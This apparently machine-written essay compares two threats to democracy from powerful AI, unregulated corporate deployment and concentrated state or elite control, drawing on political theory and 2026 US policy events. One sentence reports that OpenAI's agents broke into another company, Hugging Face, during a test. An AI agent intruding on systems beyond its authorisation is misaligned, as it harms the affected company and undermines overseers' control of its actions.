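# Preserving Democratic Institutions under Powerful AI: Between Unregulated Deployment and Concentrated Control

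## The two dangers and the institutions at stake

AI governance is the body of laws, promises and institutions that determine who may build powerful AI systems, who may use them and who is accountable for the results. AI systems already write software and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and their developers expect to build far more capable ones. People who worry about what this will do to democracy tend to fear one of two outcomes. One is that private companies will release such systems with no public check. The other is that a few officials or executives will take control of the technology in the name of safety, and nobody will be able to take it back from them.

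### What democratic institutions do for citizens

*On Democracy*, by the political scientist Robert Dahl (2015), gives a standard list of what a democratic country needs: elected officials, free and frequent elections, freedom of expression, sources of information that no government or single group controls, the freedom to form associations (including parties), and the extension of all these rights to every adult who lives permanently in the country. Millions of people cannot meet in one place to make laws, so they elect others to do it, and they control those others mainly by the threat of dismissal at the next election. The threat works only if voters can find out what their rulers did and can organise an opposition to replace them.

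Dahl's list leaves out courts and the civil service. In *Who Decides What Is Democratic?*, Adam Przeworski (2024) uses a narrower definition, under which a country is democratic if and only if its people are free to choose and remove governments, but he still finds that democracy needs both. Neutral officials must run elections, the law must be public and stable, and judges must ensure that incumbents follow the rules. Together, the two accounts give a working list of the democratic institutions through which citizens choose, check and remove those who rule: competitive elections, legislatures, independent courts, a law-bound civil service, a free press and free association.

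On Przeworski's account, democratic institutions give citizens a way to fight over who governs without bloodshed. The losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance. Americans who thought the elections of 2000 and 2004 were a disaster could wait for 2008. Przeworski (2014), in *Peaceful transitions of power have been rare in modern states*, looked at more than 3,000 elections since 1788 and found that governments seldom changed hands peacefully through elections, although countries that acquired the habit tended to keep it. Even since the Second World War, power has changed hands through 320 coups as well as 555 elections, according to Przeworski's lecture *Democracy* (2024).

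Scholars disagree about how healthy these institutions are today. The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, and for the first time in over 50 years it does not class the United States as a liberal democracy. Przeworski denies that there is a worldwide crisis in *Professor Przeworski*, an interview with the European Center for Populism Studies (ECPS). These views probably differ partly because they rest on different measures. V-Dem's headline figure describes the average person in the world, so populous countries weigh heavily in it, and a "liberal democracy" must do more than let voters remove a government.

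### Frontier models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers reach that level largely through scale. Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until it performs well on a vast body of data. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) reviews the evidence that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers add compute, data and parameters. It cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations, some 10,000 times the scale of the models Epoch started from, will likely be feasible by 2030. Few organisations can pay for training runs of that size.

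Compute is attractive to regulators as a trigger for legal duties because a developer can estimate it before the model exists and needs large data centres to supply it. However, it is only a rough measure of capability. Bullock and colleagues report that improvements made after training, such as better prompting or access to software tools, were mostly equivalent to increasing training compute at least fivefold, and often cost less than 1% of the original training run. A model below a legal compute threshold can therefore become much more capable than the threshold implies, without any new training run that a regulator would notice.

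Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model. Most frontier developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for misuse and cut off a customer. When a developer instead releases an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and modify it, and the developer can no longer cut anyone off or recall the copies.

In late 2026, a handful of companies make the most capable AI models. The firm Artificial Analysis combines many tests into one index. Claude Opus 5.5, made by the American company Anthropic, ranked first in late September with 58 points, according to the firm's page *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* (2026). Earlier that month, another Anthropic model had tied with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53 (*Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, 2026). Google, Meta and xAI, also American, compete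 with them. The strongest open-weight models come from China. Xiaomi claims 46.3 points for its best model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). One index is a crude measure, and it omits models that companies have built but not released. Still, the number of leading companies would be small by any plausible count.

### Unregulated deployment and concentrated control

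Unregulated deployment means that developers decide what AI to build and release, subject only to general law and their own promises. A company that defrauds its customers can still be taken to court, but no public institution makes decisions about the AI itself.

A company could train a model that can hold persuasive conversations with millions of voters at once and find flaws in the software that election offices use. Its executives might put the model on sale three days after reading their own staff's test results, because a rival is about to do the same. No official would have seen the results. Legislators would learn of the release from the news, and election offices would learn of it when problems began. A model can also do damage without being on sale. By OpenAI's own account, its agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026.

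Under concentrated control, a small group of officials, executives or both decides who may build and use the most capable AI, and outsiders cannot readily overrule it. Suppose the government is alarmed by the same model and forbids its sale. A committee of nine people, some from the security services and some from the company, decides who gets access. The tests are secret, and the president's staff and the intelligence agencies may use the model, but not the opposition, the courts or the newspapers. Even if every member of the committee sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe, voters cannot find out what the committee does with the model, and its members can use the model against anyone who tries to remove them.

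The political theorist Danielle Allen and the economist Glen Weyl described a similar pair of dangers. The summary of their essay in the Journal of Democracy's *Can Democracy Survive AI?* lists "twin perils": democratic control over key state functions collapses, or political and economic power gathers in a few hands. Companies could bring about the second peril without any government involvement.

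### The narrow corridor

The best-known theory of how a country can avoid both lawlessness and despotism comes from *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, which predates the current AI debate. Acemoglu restated its argument briefly in the Atlantic Council's *Creating another wave of democracy* (2024). He and Robinson measure the power of society, which is people's ability to organise, act on their own norms and take part in politics even when the authorities resist. They also measure the power of the state, which is the capacity of its institutions and the strength of the elites who control them.

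A state far more powerful than its society is a "despotic Leviathan" (Leviathan is Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), which imposes its wishes without asking anyone. When society is far stronger, the state is an "absent Leviathan", too weak to enforce laws or protect people from one another. In *James Robinson*, Nick Spencer's interview with Robinson about the book, Robinson gives China as an example of the first and Yemen, Lebanon and large parts of Africa as examples of the second. The narrow corridor lies between these extremes, and a state inside it is a "shackled Leviathan", with state and society each strong enough to check the other.

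A weak state is not a safe alternative, because people without a state are not free either. They keep the peace through what Acemoglu and Robinson call the cage of norms, restrictive customs that, according to MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty*, people live under to avoid violence when no state exists to prevent it. Even a review of Acemoglu and Robinson's book published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, grants that the cage is among the most serious arguments against anarchy, before turning to the book's problems.

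*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2022) uses a model of a contest between elites and society to argue that a strong society makes for a stronger state. Elites invest in state capacity, such as the ability to tax, while society invests in its ability to act together. Both investments help to provide public goods, and both help the side that makes them win control of policy. Capacity also becomes easier to add once a side has passed a certain threshold, so a modest early lead can grow into dominance. A dominant elite has little reason to keep building capacity, because nobody is pushing back. Both sides keep investing only when they are closely matched, so the state that ends up with the most capacity is one that society can resist. Acemoglu and Robinson call this race the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who runs to stay in place.

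Acemoglu argues that citizens will let state agencies collect more information if they are confident that no upstart politician can misuse it.

The model has two implications for AI. The first is that the effect of a push toward a stronger state depends on where a country starts. The same push can move a country with a weak state into the corridor and move a balanced one out of it into despotism. If that holds for AI, a law that puts a ministry in charge of all large data centres could greatly help one country and badly harm another, so it could not be judged good or bad in general. The second implication is that an AI statute with excellent safeguards would still be fragile without an organised public behind it. Acemoglu told MIT News that democracy and liberty do not come from "checks and balances or from clever institutional design" but from people who mobilise to defend them.

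The theory deserves some caution. Its three European cases, Prussia for the despotic path, Montenegro for the weak state and Switzerland for the balance, were picked to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it. The model also has only two players, the elite and society, which makes it hard to place a company with the world's most capable AI. The company's executives count as part of the elite if they control the state. Otherwise they are formally part of society, alongside trade unions and parish councils, which seems wrong. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) avoids the problem by treating people, the state and enterprises as separate actors. It also adds certain AI systems as a fourth actor, but one can treat enterprises as a separate actor without accepting that addition.

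With that correction, the corridor works well enough as a model of the two dangers. Concentrated government control is on the side of the despotic Leviathan, and unregulated deployment is on the side of the absent one. Bullock and colleagues work out this comparison for AI that matches human abilities. According to Dizikes (2026), in *Retooling to help democracy revive*, Acemoglu's theory was always about protection from both the state and other groups in society. A company too strong for any government to restrain would be one of those groups.

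### How much regulation, and how few in power

People usually treat AI policy as a choice between more regulation and less. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe a debate that swings between the fear of stifling innovation and the fear of catastrophic harm, and observe that existing rules leave the concentration of power "comparatively underexamined". The programmer Jeremy Howard did make power the central issue in a 2023 essay opposing a white paper that proposed licences for frontier models. But people still tend to treat how much regulation there is and how few people hold power as one question.

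An unregulated AI market can still be highly concentrated. A country might pass no AI law at all and find that three companies own nearly all the computing power, hire most of the specialists and set the terms for everyone else. Regulation, meanwhile, can disperse power. Election law, for example, is extensive regulation whose purpose is to ensure that rulers can be removed. Similarly, a statute that forces a dominant developer to admit outside examiners takes some power away from that developer. But regulation can also concentrate power, as when a statute lets one agency pick the only permitted developer.

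Licensing and independent audits can each disperse power or concentrate it. Licensing requires developers to get a public authority's permission before they train or release a model. An independent audit is an examination of a developer's models and practices by a body the developer does not control. How much power either one disperses depends on details such as who appoints the authority, who pays the auditor and whether anyone can appeal.

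Superintelligence, which some people want to ban, is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot to study a question and recommend an answer.

| Option | Who may build and use powerful AI | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | Any developer, and the customers it accepts | The company's own board; courts, under general law only |
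| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware may use and modify a released model; few can afford to train one | Courts can punish a user; nobody can recall the model |
| Public AI | A publicly funded body builds; citizens and researchers use | The legislature that funds it |
| Disclosure, audits and liability | Any developer that reports, admits auditors and pays for harm | Regulators and courts, often after release |
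| Licensing | Developers with a permit, and their customers | The licensing authority; courts and legislature, if the law allows it |
| Ban on superintelligence | Nobody, for superintelligence; other AI stays available | The legislature or the treaty's members |
| Exclusive state or joint project | A small group and those it admits | Often nobody outside the group |
| Limits on those in power | Officials and executives, for lawful and recorded purposes | Courts, legislators and inspectors |
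| Decisions by legislatures, advised by citizens' assemblies | Whoever the law permits | Voters, at the next election |

Licensing and an exclusive project have much the same effect on a start-up without a permit, since both shut it out. For a voter, the difference is in the table's right-hand column. A licensing authority that must publish its reasons and defend them before a judge is very different from a committee that meets in secret, but an emergency decree could turn the authority into such a committee without changing which companies hold a permit.

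## Why governments need their citizens, and how AI could change that

Citizen leverage is the power people hold over rulers because rulers need their work, taxes, military service and compliance. An emergency decree, for example, has no effect until clerks process it and police officers enforce it, and everyone else has to keep working and paying tax while it is in force. If enough of these people stop, the rulers who issued the decree are in trouble. Several recent writers on AI think this leverage may protect people at least as much as their votes do, and that AI could take it away.

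### How dependence gives elections their force

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, draw on older political science to argue that governments need their citizens. They cite the sociologist Charles Tilly for the view that states became more inclusive because rulers relied on the population for labour, taxes and soldiers. A ruler who needed a motivated army, or a workforce that could read, had a selfish reason to build schools and extend political rights. No government has enough police to force everyone to obey every day, and the paper takes from the political scientist Margaret Levi the point that states keep order and collect taxes mostly because people comply voluntarily.

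This dependence matters most when a ruler wants to break the rules. Suppose a president loses an election and decides to stay in office. The president needs people to alter the count, clear protesters from the square, and tell the judges that nobody will enforce their ruling. Any of these people can refuse or resign. Workers can also strike, which costs the president's backers their profits and the treasury its revenue. Przeworski argued that losers accept defeat because they expect another chance to win. The prospect of mass refusal is a second reason, and it applies even to a president who doesn't expect to win again.

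Autocrats face a weaker version of the same constraint, since even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. But this dependence does not guarantee democracy. The Soviet Union depended on millions of workers and soldiers, yet gave them no real vote. People can use their leverage only if they can organise, and the Soviet authorities took great care to prevent that.

AI could replace the people whose refusal to cooperate restrains a government. If AI systems do most of the work, most tax revenue will come from the companies that own or use them, and a strike will cost the treasury little. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd that might include their relatives, whereas an autonomous weapon fires unless someone has designed it not to. And if AI systems draft and interpret the law, fewer officials will be able to apply a cruel rule leniently. These changes would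 not abolish elections or courts, but a ruler would face much weaker consequences for ignoring an election result or a court ruling.

Kulveit and colleagues call the overall process gradual disempowerment. Humans slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in each, and nobody has to plan it. Politicians might still debate bills and cast the final vote, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is.

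In an interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told Zershaaneh Qureshi how this might look in the United States. Qureshi had objected that Americans would never give up political rights that people had spent decades winning. Hadshar agreed, and said she did not expect anyone to take the vote away. In her scenario, nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state handouts wins. Small groups inside the parties use biased AI systems run by big technology companies to help pick the candidates, and they choose people who approve of what those companies are doing. Voters go along with it because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and where the country invests.

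Hadshar offers this as a story, but it is still useful because many people assume that democracy can end only with a coup or some other sudden seizure of power. In her version, elections lose their importance so gradually that a historian would struggle to say when they stopped mattering.

### The price of repression

Robinson and Acemoglu (2005), in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, base their theory of democratisation on a conflict of interest. Most citizens prefer democracy because it gives them power over how the country shares out its resources, and elites oppose it for the same reason. But people without a vote can still threaten disorder or revolution, so elites have to respond.

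An elite facing mass protest could promise to redistribute some money. But protesters cannot stay in the streets forever, and once they go home the elite can take the money back. The protesters know this, so they do not believe the promise. Extending the vote is more credible because it changes who will make the decision next year. An elite therefore concedes democracy when repression would be worse for it than redistribution and nobody would believe a promise to redistribute without extending the vote.

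Suppose an elite expects democracy to cost it 20% of its income in higher taxes and repression to cost it 30% (all figures here are illustrative). The 30% consists of 18% in output lost to strikes and 12% for soldiers, informers and the risk that they change sides. Democracy costs the elite less, so it concedes. Now suppose that AI systems take over most of the work and most of the policing. Strikes then cost 6% and the security forces 4%, so repression costs 10% in total. The elite now chooses repression, although it is no crueller than before and the citizens' demands haven't changed.

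| Illustrative case | Cost of democracy to the elite | Cost of repression (strikes + security forces) | The elite's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing automated | 20% | 18% + 12% = 30% | Concede democracy |
| Policing automated | 20% | 18% + 4% = 22% | Concede democracy |
| Policing and labour automated | 20% | 6% + 4% = 10% | Repress |

The middle row is there because the two kinds of automation may arrive at different times. Surveillance is already getting cheaper, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour that states need to watch people on a large scale. With the figures in the table, cheap policing alone does not change the outcome, because strikes would still cost the elite too much. But the margin is thin. If strikes cost 15% instead of 18%, automated policing would bring the total down to 19%, and the elite would repress while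 it still needed most of its workers.

The cost of democracy can also change. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 1999) argues that inequality makes democracy more expensive for the rich and gives them a stronger motive to overthrow it. If AI sends most income to the people who own it, both sides of the comparison will shift against democracy at once. Hadshar's scenario fits the same framework, but there the oligarchs make democracy cheap by controlling who stands for office. Elections cost them only the handouts, so they have no reason to abolish elections.

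The theory may be incomplete because it treats the elite as a single decision-maker that fears revolt. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) acknowledges that other scholars give more weight to competition within the elite. Where rival factions extended the vote to win allies against each other, fear of revolt was not their only motive, and the rivalry would remain even if AI removed that fear.

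### What oil-rich states suggest

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, look for evidence in rentier states, whose governments already have a large income that does not come from their people's work. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries with diverse economies, a pattern known as the resource curse. It has many causes, but Drago and Laine stress that a government gains little from educating a taxable population if it can get its money from oil or minerals. They use the term "intelligence curse" for the same loss of incentive in states and companies that can use AI in place of people.

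Drago and Laine also propose a way to detect the curse early. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the revenue of the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If other rich countries start to rely on AI companies for revenue as these two rely on oil, they would say that the curse is taking hold.

Rentier states differ widely, however. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both were desperately poor when their autocrats came to power in the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, as public services expanded. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from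 263 to 109 over the same period, because the president's small entourage kept the money. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for a tax on AI, says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's child mortality figures.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt, which fits the theory of democratisation fairly well. A ruler with oil money does not need taxpayers, so the danger of an uprising determines how generous he has to be. In Oman, this danger led the sultan to build clinics, but he kept his power and the country did not become a democracy. Drago and Laine doubt that the fear of revolt would survive advanced AI, because a government with such AI could spot nearly every serious threat early and use cheap autonomous drones against an armed uprising. They add that a regime that gave way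 once can always return to repression.

Norway is the awkward case for Drago and Laine's argument. It found oil when it was already a stable democracy with honest officials, working courts and an attentive press. It is still a democracy, and its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway does not appear to be a fluke. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This is probably the best evidence against the intelligence curse, at least for countries that are democracies today. Drago and Laine rightly reply that few countries are as well governed as Norway was, but in doing so they concede that good institutions can overcome the incentive.

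A better reply is that Norway's government still needs its citizens. If oil supplies 30% of state revenue, the rest comes from elsewhere, and people still drill the wells, run the hospitals and serve in the army. Norway shows that a democracy can absorb a very large windfall, but not what happens when a state can do without nearly everyone, because no state has ever been in that position. Oil also runs out, which gives even a greedy government some reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them. According to Drago and Laine, AI would give it no such reason, because AI keeps improving and does not run out.

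### How long habits and constitutions might last

The example of the elite assumed a country that did not yet have democracy. An established democracy is harder to remove. Suppose that overturning the constitution would cost the elite another 15% of its income, because judges would rule against it, officials would resign and foreign partners would leave. Repression would then cost 25% (the original 10% plus 15%), more than the 20% that democracy costs, so the elite would leave the constitution alone. In this case, democracy lasts even after the conditions that produced it are gone. These figures are also illustrative, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

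The extra cost can change, though. Part of it comes from people who would refuse to cooperate, so it shrinks if AI replaces them. It also has to exceed the gap between the other two costs. If growing inequality raised the cost of democracy from 20% to 30%, the same constitution would no longer be enough.

Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions have great inertia, but argue that material incentives outweigh this in the long run. One of their examples comes from *Anarchy as Architect* by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so only a small class of chariot-riding warriors could have them, and they dominated everyone else. Iron was plentiful enough to equip whole armies of foot soldiers, and power spread more widely. The example supports the idea that rulers share power with the people they need. But such changes can take centuries, and most people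 now alive would be reassured if democracy lasted another two hundred years after citizens lost their leverage.

Pensioners provide a closer test. Most have stopped working, no army will conscript them, and many pay little income tax, yet politicians in rich democracies court them eagerly. Their influence comes almost entirely from their votes. But pensioners live among people who still have leverage and who expect to retire one day, which would not be true in a country where everyone depended on the state. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if the government becomes the main distributor of wealth produced by AI, citizens will need the government while it no longer needs them. A universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen) could therefore prevent poverty without restoring any of the lost leverage, and people would have to trust the government to keep paying.

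### Whether AI will replace people quickly, or at all

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute an earlier step in the argument. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. New methods can appear suddenly, but they make little difference until companies turn them into products and people change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when owners redesigned whole buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

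Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Epic, a health software company, built a newer tool to detect sepsis. It looked accurate in testing but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been detecting the doctor's diagnosis.

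If they are right, governments will need their citizens for a long time. But a ruler who wants to watch dissidents may tolerate more mistakes than a hospital would. Doctors complained when the sepsis tool failed, whereas a secret police force that wrongly flags a thousand people can question all of them, and the mistakes may even help to frighten everybody else. So repression could become cheap well before the rest of the economy has changed, as in the middle row of the table.

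Slow change also postpones the problem without removing it. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay responds that people will move on to tasks AI does not yet do, and that more and more jobs will consist of controlling AI systems. Someone who supervises software doing the work of a hundred people could cause a lot of trouble by walking out.

The economist Anton Korinek is less confident that new tasks will save the value of labour. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, writes the output of an industrial economy as

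Y = A F(K, L)

where A is technology, K is capital such as machinery, and L is human labour. Owners can build more machinery but cannot quickly produce more people, so labour has been the bottleneck, and the average return to it has grown about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution. If AI and robots can do anything a person can do, the equation becomes

Y = A F(K, L + M)

where M is machine labour. A worker now competes with something that any investor can add more of, and wages fall as machines accumulate. People would still have a comparative advantage in some tasks, but that does not guarantee them a good living. Horses still have a comparative advantage over humans at some things too, Korinek notes, and the combustion engine ruined their economic value all the same.

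He does expect some demand for human workers to last. Many patients will want a human therapist, parents will want human childcare, and believers will want human clergy. These jobs could keep people busy and even well paid, but they would do less to give them leverage over governments, because few governments would fall if therapists, footballers and priests all went on strike. The law may help more, since it currently requires judges, politicians and company officers to be human, which keeps some people in positions where they can refuse to go along.

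### What jobs and adoption figures can show

In 2026 people still do most of the work in every large economy, and governments still depend on taxing them. Both believers in the argument and sceptics expect this. Hadshar told Qureshi that if AI stopped improving at its late-2025 level, she would worry about moderate concentrations of power but not extreme ones. Her worry about extreme concentrations depends on AI improving further, so high employment in 2026 is not evidence against it.

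Wages are not much more informative. Korinek describes one scenario in which humans always have tasks left to do and wages rise indefinitely. In another, full automation arrives within 20 years, and wages grow at first but collapse before automation is complete. The two scenarios look much alike in their early years, so we cannot tell from a good year for wages which one we are in. He also describes a scenario in which wages collapse after a burst of automation and later recover. Workers would then regain their economic leverage, though a government might have used the years in between to change the rules.

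Drago and Laine expect most large firms to stop hiring entry-level staff before they lay anyone off, and then to automate more senior jobs level by level. Researchers can test this prediction against employment figures. A fall in junior hiring in 2026, concentrated in work that AI does well, would fit the first stage, but firms also cut junior hiring when business is bad or borrowing is expensive. Nor would such a fall establish that the later stages will follow.

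Adoption surveys, even those that count hours, don't show whether an employer could keep running if the staff walked out, and workers' leverage depends on that. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That share is probably higher two years later. The figures most worth watching change more slowly. One is labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. Another is the share of government revenue that comes from people's earnings. A large and lasting fall in both would be evidence that rulers need their citizens less.

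### Why neither a free market nor central control prevents it

Under unregulated deployment, citizens could lose their leverage even if no one intends it. A company that keeps people involved in every decision may lose customers to one that does not, and governments automate to keep up with other governments. Carvalho considers what would happen if human-level AI were cheap enough for anyone to run. The leading companies would lose much of their market power, which would help, but he argues that the mutual dependence between owners and workers would break down no matter how many companies sold AI. A hundred firms competing to sell artificial workers would replace human workers as thoroughly as a monopoly would, and perhaps sooner, because their prices would be lower.

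Under concentrated control, rulers could cause the same loss deliberately and choose its order, perhaps automating the police and the civil service first. Kulveit and colleagues explain that this is attractive because AI officials, if rulers can control them, do not take bribes, build their own power bases or object on grounds of conscience. Even a well-meaning committee would hold these tools, and it would pass them on to successors who might not be well-meaning.

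The two dangers could also merge. Carvalho imagines a scenario, which he calls a tail risk, in which the American government exempts AI companies from ordinary rules to keep them ahead of China, then finances them and guards their models, until the state and the industry can no longer be told apart. Income tax receipts would fall as people lost their jobs, and the government would have to make a deal with the companies to replace the revenue. The companies would then gain considerable power over government spending, much as taxpayers once did.

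Hadshar told Qureshi that government oversight of AI companies might make a coup by a company less likely but abuse by the government more likely. She was more hopeful about ordinary people, who each still have a little power and might use AI tools to coordinate faster and push for their interests more effectively than any majority has before. They would be in the strongest position to do this while employers and governments still need them.

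## Leaving safety to the developers

Congress has passed no law on when a company may release a frontier model, so companies in the United States mostly decide for themselves. Some people who want to keep it that way believe AI will upend society. They argue that a government that acts too early will probably act badly, and that its mistakes will be hard to undo.

### The case for light regulation

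Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in September 2025, he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more, and said that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He still opposes most plans to regulate AI, because he thinks regulation "invites path dependency". Companies, lawyers and officials organise themselves around a rule, and after a few years the rule is hard to replace, even if it was a mistake.

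One of Ball's examples is how models learn. Companies want systems that can pick up a new skill on the job, as a person would. They might do this by giving a model a huge working memory, in which case regulators could carry on much as before. Or they might let the model change its own weights as it works. Then the model that customers use in June would differ from the one that testers examined in January, and a law built around tests before release would miss much of the danger. Ball does not want to write a law that assumes either answer. He is also unsure about open-weight models. He thinks they could stop a few companies from becoming too powerful, and that regulation might harm open-weight models, but admits they could be a terrible idea.

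Officials also know less than the engineers they would regulate. SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary* summarizes a June 2026 essay in which Ball complains that almost nobody who sets federal AI policy has worked at a frontier developer. Paul Roetzer, SmarterX's founder, guesses that the country has at most 500 top-tier AI researchers and doubts that any will leave for a government job. A safety standard could be obsolete two or three months after officials write it. Koonin (2026), at the Hoover Institution, thinks governments can regulate domestic uses of AI, but that limits on developing frontier models are much harder to enforce because compliance is so hard to verify.

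General law already covers many harmful uses of AI. Using AI to break into a hospital's computers is a crime whether or not there is an AI statute. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, argues that governments should write clear rules against specific kinds of misuse and perhaps require identity checks on customers who want the most sensitive capabilities. He also points out that defenders need powerful AI as much as attackers do. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software, delaying its release by three months prevents the hospital from using it to fix them during that time. Delay is also expensive for the developer. According to SmarterX, Ball says that companies earn back the cost of training a frontier model in the first few months of broad sales.

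A regulator could also end up serving interest groups instead of the public. In Wiblin's summary of the podcast, Ball predicts that therapists, screenwriters and teachers' unions will use AI rules to protect their jobs. An agency that Congress created to prevent catastrophes might then spend years deciding who may offer counselling.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ball, objected that a government that waits until it can see the danger may have no time left to act. Ball's record is a partial answer. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models. About a month after the bill was last amended, he tried OpenAI's o1-preview, a model that reasons at length before answering, and concluded that progress would be faster than he had thought. In 2025 he supported SB 53, a milder successor. He also favours whistleblower protections, transparency rules and public work on biosecurity and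 cybersecurity. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) even propose a type of statute that would cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

Ball is most persuasive about detailed technical standards, which would probably age badly, and much less persuasive about general law. He knows this, and mocked the idea that lawsuits are enough when he told Wiblin, "The terrorist is liable for the pandemic." Waiting also works only if the government eventually acts under rules that citizens can see, and in June 2026 it acted without rules they could see.

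### What Executive Order 14409 allows

President Trump planned to sign an order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026 but postponed it, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier outline included a request that companies give the government 90 days of access before a public release. Defense One (2026) reported that the version Trump signed on 2 June cut this to 30 days.

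In the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Participation is voluntary for developers. They may give the government up to 30 days with such a model before any other trusted partner gets it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

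The order gives agencies no new power to require licences, but it leaves their existing powers in place. Section 3(c) begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, and section 5(a) preserves whatever authority agencies have under other laws. An agency that could already stop a release therefore still can. Defense One went further than the text when it reported that the order forbids agencies to require licences. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) also goes further, describing a door slammed on an "FDA for AI", a body that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines.

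On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Anthropic said it had no choice but to switch the models off for everyone. It restored access to Fable about two weeks later (Bove, 2026).

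OpenAI was next, releasing GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) gives these dates and adds that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it.

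Ball worked for Trump, and the Center for American Progress is a progressive think tank that fiercely criticises Trump, but they agree that the voluntary programme had become a licensing system. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. He had an interest in the answer because he had just taken a job at OpenAI, as *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) had reported a week earlier. The Center for American Progress worries more about elections. It warns that under a secret system, a president could let the Republican National Committee use the latest models before a vote and keep them from the Democrats. It gives no evidence that this has happened, but under secret rules the Democrats might never find out if it did.

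For a few weeks, then, the United States had light regulation in law but something close to concentrated control in practice. The lack of a statute did not stop the government from intervening, but it did so without published criteria, and companies had to guess what would satisfy it. A supporter of light regulation could reply that officials overreached, and that a statute would only have given them more power to misuse. That would be true of a badly written statute.

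### How a company regulates itself

Under self-regulation, a company writes a safety framework that lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards each requires. Its staff test every new model for those abilities. Executives compare the results with the framework and decide whether to release the model, delay it or add protections.

Suppose a developer's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model "can break into a well-defended network". In testing, the model breaks into such a network in three of 50 attempts. The testers think it has met the threshold, but the product team replies that the test network was smaller than a real one. Building the safeguards would take two months, and a rival plans to launch a similar model on Thursday. The chief executive has to decide whether to build them, and nobody outside the company will see the test results.

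In a company that writes its own safety framework, the same executives set the standard, judge whether a model meets it, and profit when it does. They may still decide well, because they know the model better than any official could and can tighten a test in an afternoon. But they can also rewrite the framework if it becomes too inconvenient.

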